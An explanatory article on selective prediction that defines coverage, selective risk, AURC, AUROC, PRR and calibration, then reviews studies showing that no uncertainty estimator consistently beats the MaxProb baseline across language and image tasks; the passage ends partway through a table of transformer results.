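# Why no single uncertainty method is best across tasks: selective prediction and the case for testing on many tasks

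## What is selective prediction, and how is a confidence estimator scored?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. Each prediction gets a confidence score, and the system withholds those with low scores. If the score works, most of the withheld predictions are wrong, and the remaining answers are more reliable than the model's answers as a whole. A hospital might let a classifier label the scans where its confidence is high and send the others to a radiologist. A question-answering system might reply "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

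*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction to the "reject option" of C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived optimal rules for trading off errors against refusals to answer, and to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, who recast the problem as a trade-off between how much a system answers and how often it errs. A confidence estimator is any rule that gives each prediction a score meant to be higher when the prediction is right. An uncertainty score is the same thing with the sign reversed. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 estimators for language models alone. Researchers who compare estimators keep finding that the best one depends on the dataset, the kind of input, the model and how the score is used.

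### Predictor, selector and threshold

A selective prediction system has two parts. The predictor $f$ turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$, which may be a class label or a piece of text. The selector $g$ decides whether the system gives that prediction out. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, write the pair as

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

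The selector itself consists of a confidence estimator $\kappa$ and a threshold $\theta$: $g(x)=1$ when $\kappa(x)>\theta$, and $g(x)=0$ otherwise. Raising $\theta$ makes the system more cautious. Now take $n$ test inputs, and let $e_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i),\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,e_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)}.$$

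Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For generated text, determining $e_i$ requires a correctness function, a rule or judge that decides whether an answer counts as right.

Coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, and accuracy on those questions need to be reported together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine two language models. A cautious one attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bold one attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the bold one gives more right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model abstains better, since the bold model might also reach 99% if it answered only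 the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Any single score over all questions depends on how it counts abstentions. Overall accuracy counts them as errors, while the rate of wrong answers counts them as successes, so a system could improve the latter by withholding answers at random.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds, with coverage on the horizontal axis, gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot it for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. At full coverage, the network misclassifies about 29% of the images. When it answers only for the half on which it is most confident, it misclassifies about 6% of those. A perfect confidence estimator would rank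 every misclassified image below every correctly classified one, so the risk would be zero at any coverage up to about 71%.

Geifman and colleagues reduce the curve to one number by averaging the selective risk over the $n$ possible thresholds. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. Two estimators, A and B, each rank the ten answers from most to least confident. A puts the errors at positions 4, 9 and 10, and B puts them at 6, 7 and 10. If the system gives only the first $k$ answers, its coverage is $k/10$ and its selective risk is the number of errors among those $k$, divided by $k$.

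| Answers given | Risk with A | Risk with B | Risk with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| 9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| AURC | 0.141 | 0.122 | 0.065 |

B has the lower risk at 50% coverage (0, against 1/5 for A), but A has the lower risk at 80% coverage (1/8, against 2/8 for B). The better choice therefore depends on what share of the questions the user needs answered.

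The user can instead fix the risk and ask for as much coverage as possible, and the better estimator again depends on the level chosen. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) recommends this measure when an application requires a specific accuracy. If the user tolerates no errors, B can answer five questions and A only three. If the user accepts a risk of 15%, A can answer eight and B still only five.

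B has the better (lower) AURC because it makes no errors in its first five answers, while A makes one at position 4. An error at position $p$ counts towards the risk at every coverage from $p$ answers upwards, so it adds $\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$ to the area. Errors made with high confidence therefore raise AURC the most, and A's error at position 4 alone accounts for 0.110 of its 0.141. A random ordering would have an expected AURC of 0.3, the model's overall error rate.

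Even the perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because a system that answers every question also gives its wrong answers. Geifman and colleagues therefore also report E-AURC, the excess over the perfect ordering's AURC. Here, E-AURC is 0.076 for A and 0.058 for B.

### AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio

The second common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Galil and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

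Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 right-wrong pairs. A misorders four of them, because it ranks its error at position 4 above the right answers at 5, 6, 7 and 8. B also misorders four, because it ranks its errors at 6 and 7 above the right answers at 8 and 9. Both estimators therefore have an AUROC of 17/21, or about 0.81. AUROC counts misordered pairs regardless of where they fall in the ranking, so it cannot distinguish these two estimators, even though a user with a fixed coverage in mind might need to. It also excludes the predictor's accuracy, whereas AURC includes it, and both properties cause problems when comparing estimators from different models.

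The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, is the usual score in work on generated text, and it needs more care because the name covers more than one quantity. In the version that Malinin and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, describe, the system hands each rejected input to an oracle, such as a human expert, who supplies the right answer. The curve shows how the error rate over all inputs falls as the share of rejected inputs grows. Random rejection gives a falling straight line and not a flat one, because, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains, the oracle repairs whatever mistakes happen to come its way. A perfect ordering brings the error to zero as soon as the share of rejected inputs equals the error rate. Then

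$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{area between the random line and the estimator's curve}}{\text{area between the random line and the perfect curve}}.$$

A PRR of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means one no better than chance. A negative value means the estimator is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. When answers are simply right or wrong, this PRR equals twice the AUROC minus one, so A and B, which have the same AUROC, also have the same PRR of 13/21, or about 0.62. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) applied the measure to whole generated sequences.

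Vashurin and colleagues use a different curve, which drops rejected answers instead of correcting them and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. Quality can be a graded score, which suits translations and summaries. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this PRR is about 0.68 for A and 0.75 for B. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when language-model agents should defer a decision, computes the ratio only up to 50% rejection, so that extreme rejection cannot inflate the result. Averaging over the six coverages from 100% down to 50% then gives about 0.56 for A and 0.50 for B. On the same ten answers, A and B therefore tie under the first definition of PRR, B scores higher under the second, and A scores higher under the third.

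### Ranking is not calibration

All of these scores depend only on the order in which an estimator puts the predictions. If someone squared every confidence value between 0 and 1, nothing in the table above would change. Calibration is a separate property, and it concerns the values themselves: among the predictions that get a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins $B_j$ by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps:

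$$\text{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses two small cases to show that good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right on half its inputs and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence gives no basis for abstaining, since any threshold accepts everything or nothing. Suppose another model gives a confidence of 1 to every right prediction and 0.9 to every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, since a threshold between the two values removes every error, but it is badly calibrated because every prediction with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong. The paper puts this model's calibration error at up to 0.9. Strictly, the error is 0.9 times the share of wrong predictions, so it approaches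 0.9 only when the model is nearly always wrong.

Galil and colleagues give an example from stock trading. One model is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Another is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acted only on the second model's 0.6 forecasts would never make a losing trade, even though 0.6 and 0.4 are poor estimates of the model's chance of being right.

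Selective prediction therefore needs a good ranking, while calibration matters when someone has to read the confidence score as a probability. Recalibration can still change the ranking, however. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability, and Galil and colleagues found that it also improved the ranking for most of the 523 image classifiers they examined.

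### What the estimators measure

Estimators use different signs of error. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and Vashurin and colleagues group them somewhat differently, but seven kinds recur in the comparisons.

The simplest confidence estimator is MaxProb, also called maximum softmax response. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into class probabilities that sum to one. MaxProb uses the largest of these probabilities as the confidence. It needs no extra data or computation, so it is the natural baseline.

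Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same input disagree. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time, runs the same input through the network many times (Varshney and colleagues used 10 runs and 30) and combines the results. A deep ensemble trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles usually give better estimates because the separately trained networks reach different solutions, while dropout only varies one solution slightly. Training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one network.

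A trained calibrator is a second model that learns from the mistakes of the first. Its builder runs the predictor on held-out examples, marks each prediction right or wrong, and trains the calibrator to tell the two apart. Kamath, Jia and Liang did this for question answering in 2020 with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which took in the length of the input and the five highest probabilities. With a language model, the calibrator can be a small probe on the network's internal activations. (The name is unfortunate, since in selective prediction only the calibrator's ranking counts.)

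Distance-based estimators measure how far an input lies from the training data. A common method fits Gaussian distributions to the network's internal representations of the training examples, then computes a new input's Mahalanobis distance from them. This distance accounts for how widely the examples spread in each direction. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, but unfamiliar inputs are not always hard.

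Text needs estimators of its own, because a language model makes a separate prediction for every token (a word or part of a word). Sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities together,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. Long answers score low for being long, so some variants average over the tokens instead. A subtler problem is that one fact can take many wordings. The model spreads its probability over all of them, and each wording may look doubtful when the fact is not.

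Methods based on agreement among sampled answers avoid this problem by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, the best-known example, groups answers that imply each other, then computes the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. The entropy is 0 if all the answers fall into one group and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Variants that only compare the answers with one another don't need access to the model's probabilities, but they still need a separate generation for each sample.

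Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in its own answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates numeric reports, where the model gives a probability or score, from linguistic ones, where the estimator infers confidence from hedging words. A related method, P(True), prompts the model with its own answer and a question about whether that answer is true, then uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the confidence score.

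### Settings, tasks and purposes

In-domain test inputs resemble the training data, out-of-domain inputs come from another source, and adversarial inputs are built to make models fail. Varshney and colleagues use all three for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they train on SNLI, the SNLI test questions are in-domain, the datasets MNLI and DNLI are out-of-domain, and sets such as HANS, built to catch models that rely on superficial cues, are adversarial. Whether a dataset is out-of-domain depends on the training data, so SNLI becomes out-of-domain when they train on MNLI.

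The task is the problem the model solves, such as inference, translation or image classification. The purpose is what someone uses the uncertainty score for, such as abstaining. Vashurin and colleagues also mention spotting out-of-distribution inputs, choosing which data to label next, detecting adversarial attacks and saving computing time.

A ranking of estimators can change with the task, or with the purpose the scores are used for even when the task and the networks stay the same. Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 networks on CIFAR-100 and computed two kinds of score from it: the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the part of that uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the networks. For finding the ensemble's own errors, the top probability of the averaged prediction, a score of the first kind, did better than disagreement (67.2 against 57.6 on the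 area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better). For recognizing images from a different collection, LSUN, disagreement did better than total uncertainty, with an AUROC of 88.4% against 82.4%.

The two purposes differ because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Varshney and colleagues point out that abstaining on every out-of-domain input would be too conservative, since models answer many of them correctly.

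### What it would mean for one method to dominate

On a single dataset with a single model, one estimator dominates another if its selective risk is no higher at any coverage and is lower at some. Users would then prefer it whatever coverage they needed. The curves for A and B cross, as is usual, so neither dominates.

Ding and colleagues prove that, for two models of equal accuracy, one risk-coverage curve dominates the other exactly when the corresponding ROC curve does. A dominating ROC curve would have more area beneath it, so the tie in AUROC between A and B rules out dominance. However, a higher AUROC does not establish dominance.

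Crossing curves occur with real models too. Galil and colleagues compare two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better overall accuracy and a better AURC, but it doesn't get more than 95% of its answers right at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%.

A method is best in the full sense only if it dominates its rivals on every dataset, with every model and in every setting. Ranking predictions by their true probability of being wrong would achieve this in theory, but no estimator has access to that probability. A comparison that reports only AURC, AUROC or PRR can show at most that one estimator has the best score on every dataset, which is a weaker claim because some curves may still cross. The claim that an estimator has the best average score is weaker still, because a method can have the best average by winning by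 a lot on two datasets and losing narrowly on ten.

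## Did any method beat the simplest baseline when language tasks were first compared?

Several methods beat MaxProb on some language tasks, but none beat it on every task and every kind of input. The main evidence is a 2022 comparison by Varshney and colleagues across 17 datasets. Before that, researchers typically tested a new estimator on one task or a few similar ones and reported a gain over MaxProb.

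### Claims before 2022

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established MaxProb as the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They measured how well MaxProb separates a classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits and 87% for CIFAR-100. On language tasks, it was 82% for judging whether film reviews were positive, 89% to 91% for sorting documents by topic, and 96% for tagging parts of speech in newspaper text, compared with 89% in tweets.

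The probabilities were misleading. The film-review classifier averaged 74% confidence in its wrong answers, and a digit classifier assigned a 91% probability to a class when its input was random noise. But wrong predictions tended to get lower confidence than right ones, so ranking predictions by confidence was useful.

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected others to beat their baseline, and they beat it themselves at one task, recognizing unfamiliar inputs. They added a module that judges how normal an input looks, partly from the network's attempt to reconstruct it. On speech recordings, the module raised the average AUROC for detecting noisy or foreign-language audio from 80% to 97%. They also asked researchers to test new methods on a variety of tasks and architectures, because results on images alone might not carry over.

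The calibrator in Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) was a serious challenger to the simplest baseline on language tasks. They trained BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to find answers in the passages of SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Users often ask questions unlike the training data, so half of the test questions came from a second, unseen dataset. To prepare for this, the calibrator could learn from a small sample of a third dataset. The second and third datasets were chosen from NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which gave 20 combinations.

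The calibrator was a random forest trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the third dataset. Its inputs included the lengths of the passage and the predicted answer. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations, with AURC multiplied by 100.

| Confidence estimator | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% |
| MaxProb, after also training the answering model on the third dataset | 19.61 | 51.8% |
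| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 18.47 | 56.1% |
| Dropout, mean of 30 runs | 18.35 | 57.5% |
| Dropout, negative variance of 30 runs | 28.13 | 24.5% |
| Calibrator with dropout inputs added | 17.31 | 60.0% |
| Perfect ordering | 9.64 | 74.9% |

With the calibrator, the system could answer 56.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% with MaxProb. Averaging the answer's probability over 30 dropout runs did about as well without any extra data, though it took 30 times the computation. Using the variance of the same 30 probabilities did far worse than MaxProb, so how well dropout works depends on which statistic is computed from the runs.

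MaxProb worked less well because the test mixed questions from SQuAD with questions from other datasets. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right for SQuAD questions but only about 45% for the others. A single threshold treats both groups alike, so the system answered too many unfamiliar questions. The calibrator could partly correct for this because its inputs included passage length, which differs between datasets. Without that input, its AURC worsened from 18.47 to 19.79.

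Two further experiments limit the claim. The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb shrank to almost nothing when the test questions came entirely from SQuAD or entirely from the unseen dataset. When the developers had samples from the dataset they would be tested on, training the answering model on those samples and keeping MaxProb worked better (an AURC of 16.35) than training a calibrator on them (17.87). Kamath and colleagues had found a better estimator for one realistic case, a mixture of familiar and unforeseen questions.

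In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) instead changed how the classifier is trained. Their "error regularization" adds a penalty whenever the model is more confident in a wrong prediction than in a right one, and they reported that it cut AURC by about 10%. Dropout variance did worse than MaxProb in 15 of their 16 comparisons on MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and the inference dataset MNLI.

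By 2022, each of these papers had favored a different method, and their tests overlapped too little to show whether any of those methods was a better general choice than MaxProb.

### The comparison across three tasks

Varshney and colleagues compared the existing methods on natural language inference, duplicate detection (deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same) and question answering, using BERT-base throughout.

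| Task | Training datasets | Other datasets named |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | SNLI, MNLI, DNLI | Adversarial: HANS, Breaking NLI, NLI-Diagnostics, Stress Test |
| Duplicate detection | QQP, MRPC | Adversarial: PAWS-QQP, PAWS-Wiki |
| Question answering | SQuAD | NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions |

The inference datasets served as out-of-domain data for one another. QQP and MRPC presumably did the same for duplicate detection, though the paper does not name the out-of-domain sets for that task. For question answering, the five datasets in the last column are the natural out-of-domain sets. The results also include an adversarial score for question answering, but the paper does not describe any of the 17 named datasets as adversarial for that task.

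The researchers compared MaxProb with dropout using 10 or 30 runs, label smoothing and three kinds of calibrator. Label smoothing discourages overconfidence by training the classifier on targets that put a little probability on the wrong labels. The confidence score is the MaxProb of that retrained model. The researchers did not apply label smoothing to question answering because it was designed for classification.

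The first calibrator was a random forest like that of Kamath and colleagues. For inference and duplicate detection, its inputs were the lengths of the two texts, the label probabilities and the predicted label. The second was a random forest that predicts a graded target,

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MaxProb} & \text{if the prediction is right}\\ 0.5-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MaxProb} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

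If MaxProb is 0.9, for example, the target is 0.95 for a correct prediction and 0.05 for an incorrect one. The third calibrator was another BERT-base model, which read the whole input text. All three learned only from held-out in-domain examples, whereas Kamath and colleagues had also used examples from another domain.

### Results in each setting

The appendix gives AURC on a scale of 0 to 100, so a score of 2.78 means an average selective risk of 2.78%. The table below shows four of the methods. "Calibrator" is the first random forest, and the out-of-domain and adversarial scores are averages over several test sets.

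| Setting | Trained on | MaxProb | Dropout, 30 runs | Label smoothing | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | SNLI | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| | MNLI | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| | DNLI | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 |
| | QQP | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| | MRPC | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.08 | 6.17 |
| | SQuAD | 6.71 | 6.00 | n/a | 6.15 |
| Out-of-domain | SNLI | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.42 | 22.47 |
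| | MNLI | 16.48 | 16.18 | 16.94 | 14.16 |
| | DNLI | 53.59 | 53.67 | 53.04 | 52.35 |
| | QQP | 31.72 | 23.61 | 27.92 | 31.09 |
| | MRPC | 40.46 | 38.21 | 39.05 | 39.82 |
| | SQuAD | 46.73 | 44.35 | n/a | 45.93 |
| Adversarial | SNLI | 32.40 | 32.47 | 31.70 | 33.00 |
| | MNLI | 28.39 | 29.18 | 28.55 | 29.57 |
| | DNLI | 51.85 | 53.24 | 53.67 | 52.91 |
| | QQP | 60.90 | 62.52 | 61.92 | 61.22 |
| | MRPC | 63.88 | 65.62 | 64.99 | 64.99 |
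| | SQuAD | 33.69 | 33.05 | n/a | 33.27 |

On in-domain data, dropout with 30 runs beat MaxProb on all six training sets. Varshney and colleagues call the gains very small and cite an average of 0.28 points on inference, but that figure matches the version with 10 runs. With 30 runs, the average gain was 0.51. Dropout with 30 runs also lowered AURC by 9% to 13% on every dataset, similar to the 10% reduction that Xin and colleagues presented as a success for their own method. Whether this is worth 30 times the computation depends on how serious an error would be.

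The out-of-domain results are mixed. The paper's text gives dropout's average improvement on inference as 0.08 points, but the sign appears to be wrong, because dropout with 30 runs averages 0.08 points worse than MaxProb there. Dropout did better elsewhere, and its gain of 8.11 points for the model trained on QQP is the largest improvement over MaxProb in the comparison. The calibrator beat MaxProb for all six training sets, but by less than 1.3 points for each except MNLI. Kamath and colleagues had found almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, so small gains are to be expected.

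On adversarial data, most methods did worse than MaxProb. Dropout's AURC on duplicate detection was worse by 1.76 points on average with 10 runs and by 1.68 with 30. On inference, the calibrator with graded targets was worse by 1.27 points. According to one passage of the paper, every method did worse than MaxProb, but in the appendix, dropout and both random forests did slightly better on question answering, as did label smoothing for the model trained on SNLI.

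The adversarial scores for duplicate detection are above 60, which is worse than the score of about 50 that random guessing would give on a task with two possible answers. When a model fails this badly, a difference of one or two points between estimators matters less than the failure itself.

The text-reading calibrator did much worse than MaxProb in most cases. On SQuAD, for instance, its in-domain AURC was 14.72, more than double MaxProb's 6.71. But it had the best score of any method on the adversarial data for the model trained on QQP.

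Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method "consistently and considerably" outperforms MaxProb in all three settings, but in most cases some other method did better. When all methods are compared across the 18 combinations of training set and setting, dropout with 30 runs had the lowest AURC nine times, while MaxProb had the lowest three times, always on adversarial data.

### The reversal between tasks

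Dropout and the calibrator each beat MaxProb in 11 of the 18 combinations, but not in the same 11. On out-of-domain duplicate detection, dropout improved on MaxProb by 5.2 points on average and the calibrator by only 0.6. On out-of-domain inference, the calibrator improved on MaxProb by 1.5 points, while dropout did slightly worse than MaxProb. The calibrator beat dropout there for each of the three training datasets.

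The evidence for the in-domain reversal is weaker. Averaged over the inference datasets, the calibrator gained 1.33 points and dropout 0.51, but nearly all of the calibrator's advantage comes from DNLI. Dropout did better on SNLI and MNLI. If those had been the only inference datasets, dropout would have won in-domain on all three tasks.

Rankings also changed between settings within one task. On duplicate detection, dropout ranked first for in-domain and out-of-domain inputs but last for adversarial inputs, which are built to fool the system. A recommendation to use dropout for duplicate detection would therefore fail in the adversarial setting.

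Varshney and colleagues attribute the DNLI result to differences in the model's accuracy across predicted labels. The model was right in 94% of cases when it predicted entailment (that one sentence follows from the other), 91% when it predicted contradiction and only 76% when it predicted neither. The random forests received the predicted label as an input, so they could learn to assign lower confidence to "neither" predictions, while MaxProb uses only the top probability. The accuracy figures make this explanation plausible, but the paper doesn't test the random forests without the label, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from that input.

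They attribute dropout's adversarial losses to the poor accuracy of the individual runs, since averaging many bad predictions need not produce a useful score. They give no accuracy figures for those runs. For the text-reading calibrator, they offer only a hypothesis: the internal representations of correctly and incorrectly answered inputs may look too similar for a second model to separate them. The benefit of going from 10 dropout runs to 30 was also a hypothesis in an earlier version of the paper, which suggested that averaging more predictions makes the output more accurate. That would lower AURC even if the ranking of right and wrong answers did not improve. (More general causes of such reversals are a separate question.)

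### What repeated trials and other methods add

The 2022 comparison used one small model and three tasks, all in English. It reports no repeated training runs, error bars or significance tests, so a difference as small as the 0.04 points between MaxProb and the calibrator on QQP could easily be due to chance. Large gaps, such as dropout's 8 points on QQP, are less likely to be due to chance, but their exact size is also uncertain.

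In *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, Gu and Hopkins (2023) addressed this weakness for in-domain data. They trained BERT-base with ten random seeds on each of six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and compared every method with MaxProb in all 60 trials. Their score, "refinement", is the same as AUROC, so it does not measure the classifier's accuracy.

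Results varied considerably from seed to seed, but dropout beat MaxProb more often than not. Its estimated chance of winning a given trial was between 62% and 85%, with 95% confidence, so MaxProb could still easily win a single run. This agrees with dropout's six wins out of six on in-domain data in 2022, and it means that MaxProb could be beaten when training and test data were alike. The other methods tested, including error regularization, showed no clear advantage, although Gu and Hopkins thought that error regularization might work better if the model trained on larger batches of examples.

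Both the mean and the variance of the dropout runs did well in these trials, which seems to contradict the poor results Xin and colleagues got for variance on three of the same datasets. The number of runs may explain part of the difference. Xin and colleagues used 10 runs in their main comparison and found that variance needed at least 20 to match MaxProb, while Gu and Hopkins used 30.

Varshney and colleagues also left out estimators that measure distance from the training data. At the same conference, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) presented *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, which tested these estimators on text classification and on named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in text). They reported that Mahalanobis distance, combined with a constraint on the network's final layers, gave the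 best results on most datasets. The constraint helps distances between internal representations reflect differences between inputs. Unlike dropout, this method needs only one run per input. The claim that existing methods could not consistently beat MaxProb therefore applies only to the methods Varshney and colleagues compared, not to every method available in 2022.

Results from Vazhentsev and colleagues also show how noisy such comparisons are. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, two ways of scoring the same kind of dropout runs differed by 1.4 points of AURC (on the paper's own scale), while the reported spread of each score was about 5 points or more.

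A second paper by Varshney, Mishra and Baral, *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems* (2022), gives a calibrator an estimate of how difficult each input is. It reports improvements over MaxProb of 15.81% in-domain and 5.64% out-of-domain on natural language inference, and of 6.19% and 13.9% on duplicate detection. It does not cover question answering or adversarial data, where most other methods had done worse than MaxProb, so its results do not show that the calibrator is better across all tasks and settings.

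Later work has not removed the need for the baseline. On ImageNet photographs, *probly* (2026) still finds a single network's own confidence "highly competitive". *MADE* (2026), which tests language models on reports of problems with medical devices, finds substantial room for better selective prediction with every type of model it examines.

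## Do images and tables show the same pattern?

Images show largely the same pattern as text. The best confidence estimator changes with the dataset, the network and the kind of input, and few methods beat MaxProb by much on in-domain images. One difference is that ensembles of networks, which Varshney and colleagues did not test, usually rank at or near the top for deciding when to abstain on in-domain images. There is less evidence on tables, and most of it comes from one large comparison.

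### Methods from four fields in one test

Four research fields propose scores for catching a classifier's mistakes: misclassification detection, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and predictive uncertainty quantification. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that these fields had worked separately, each with its own tests and baselines. Its FD-Shifts benchmark runs the same tests on methods from all four.

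It uses six image collections: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON), everyday photographs sorted into broad categories (BREEDS), CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, and house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN). Each has an in-domain test. Another 17 tests change the images in one of three ways:

- Sub-class shift (four tests) keeps the classes but changes what they contain. A classifier that learned "bear" from some breeds meets others, or a tissue classifier receives images from a different hospital.
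- Corruption (two tests) applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of intensity.
- New-class shift (eleven tests) mixes in images that belong to none of the classes the network knows. Some resemble the training images, and others come from a completely different collection.

In the eleven new-class tests, every image of an unknown class counts as an error, because the classifier cannot label it correctly. The researchers also remove images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. These tests therefore measure how well a score separates unknown classes from known ones, while the other twelve measure how well it detects ordinary mistakes.

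The scores tested include MaxProb, the entropy of the class probabilities, and several scores computed from 50 dropout runs. ConfidNet is a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses the probability placed on that option as the score. A method by DeVries and Taylor trains the network to produce a separate confidence value. The maximum logit (the largest raw output before the softmax) and Mahalanobis distance come from out-of-distribution detection.

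Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and fine-tuned a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They computed Mahalanobis distance only for the transformer. Most results are averages over five training runs.

They report AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 86.1 means an average selective risk of 8.61%. The language tasks use a 0-to-100 scale, so multiplying their scores by ten puts them on the same scale.

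### What "none beat the baseline" means

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. However, their "softmax baseline" covers two scores, MaxProb from a single run and MaxProb averaged over the dropout runs. At least one of them was best or close to best on every in-domain, sub-class and corruption test.

Plain MaxProb did less well than the main result suggests. With the convolutional networks, it did not have the lowest AURC in any of the 23 tests, while nine of the other eleven scores came first or tied for first at least once. A user who knew in advance which test applied could always have chosen a better score than MaxProb, but the best score varied from test to test.

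The same method can do well on one image dataset and poorly on another. ConfidNet's AURC (lower is better) was 143 on in-domain wildlife images, more than double MaxProb's 62.3, but 5.04 on in-domain tissue images, half of MaxProb's 10.1. The method of DeVries and Taylor had the best score on in-domain CIFAR-10 (5.22 against 5.62) and the worst on in-domain tissue images (33.8).

The method that ranked first most often trains the network with the DeepGamblers loss, but then uses MaxProb averaged over dropout runs instead of the abstention option. It was first or joint first in eight tests, but second to last on tissue images from another hospital, where its AURC was 273, compared with 143 for plain MaxProb.

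### Distance works for unfamiliar images and fails on familiar ones

The transformer results contain larger reversals. In the table below, "mixed with" means that the network was trained on the first image collection, then tested on that collection's test images together with images from the second.

| Test images | MaxProb | Dropout, 50 runs | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, in-domain | 86.1 | 113 | 188 |
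| Tissue, in-domain | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
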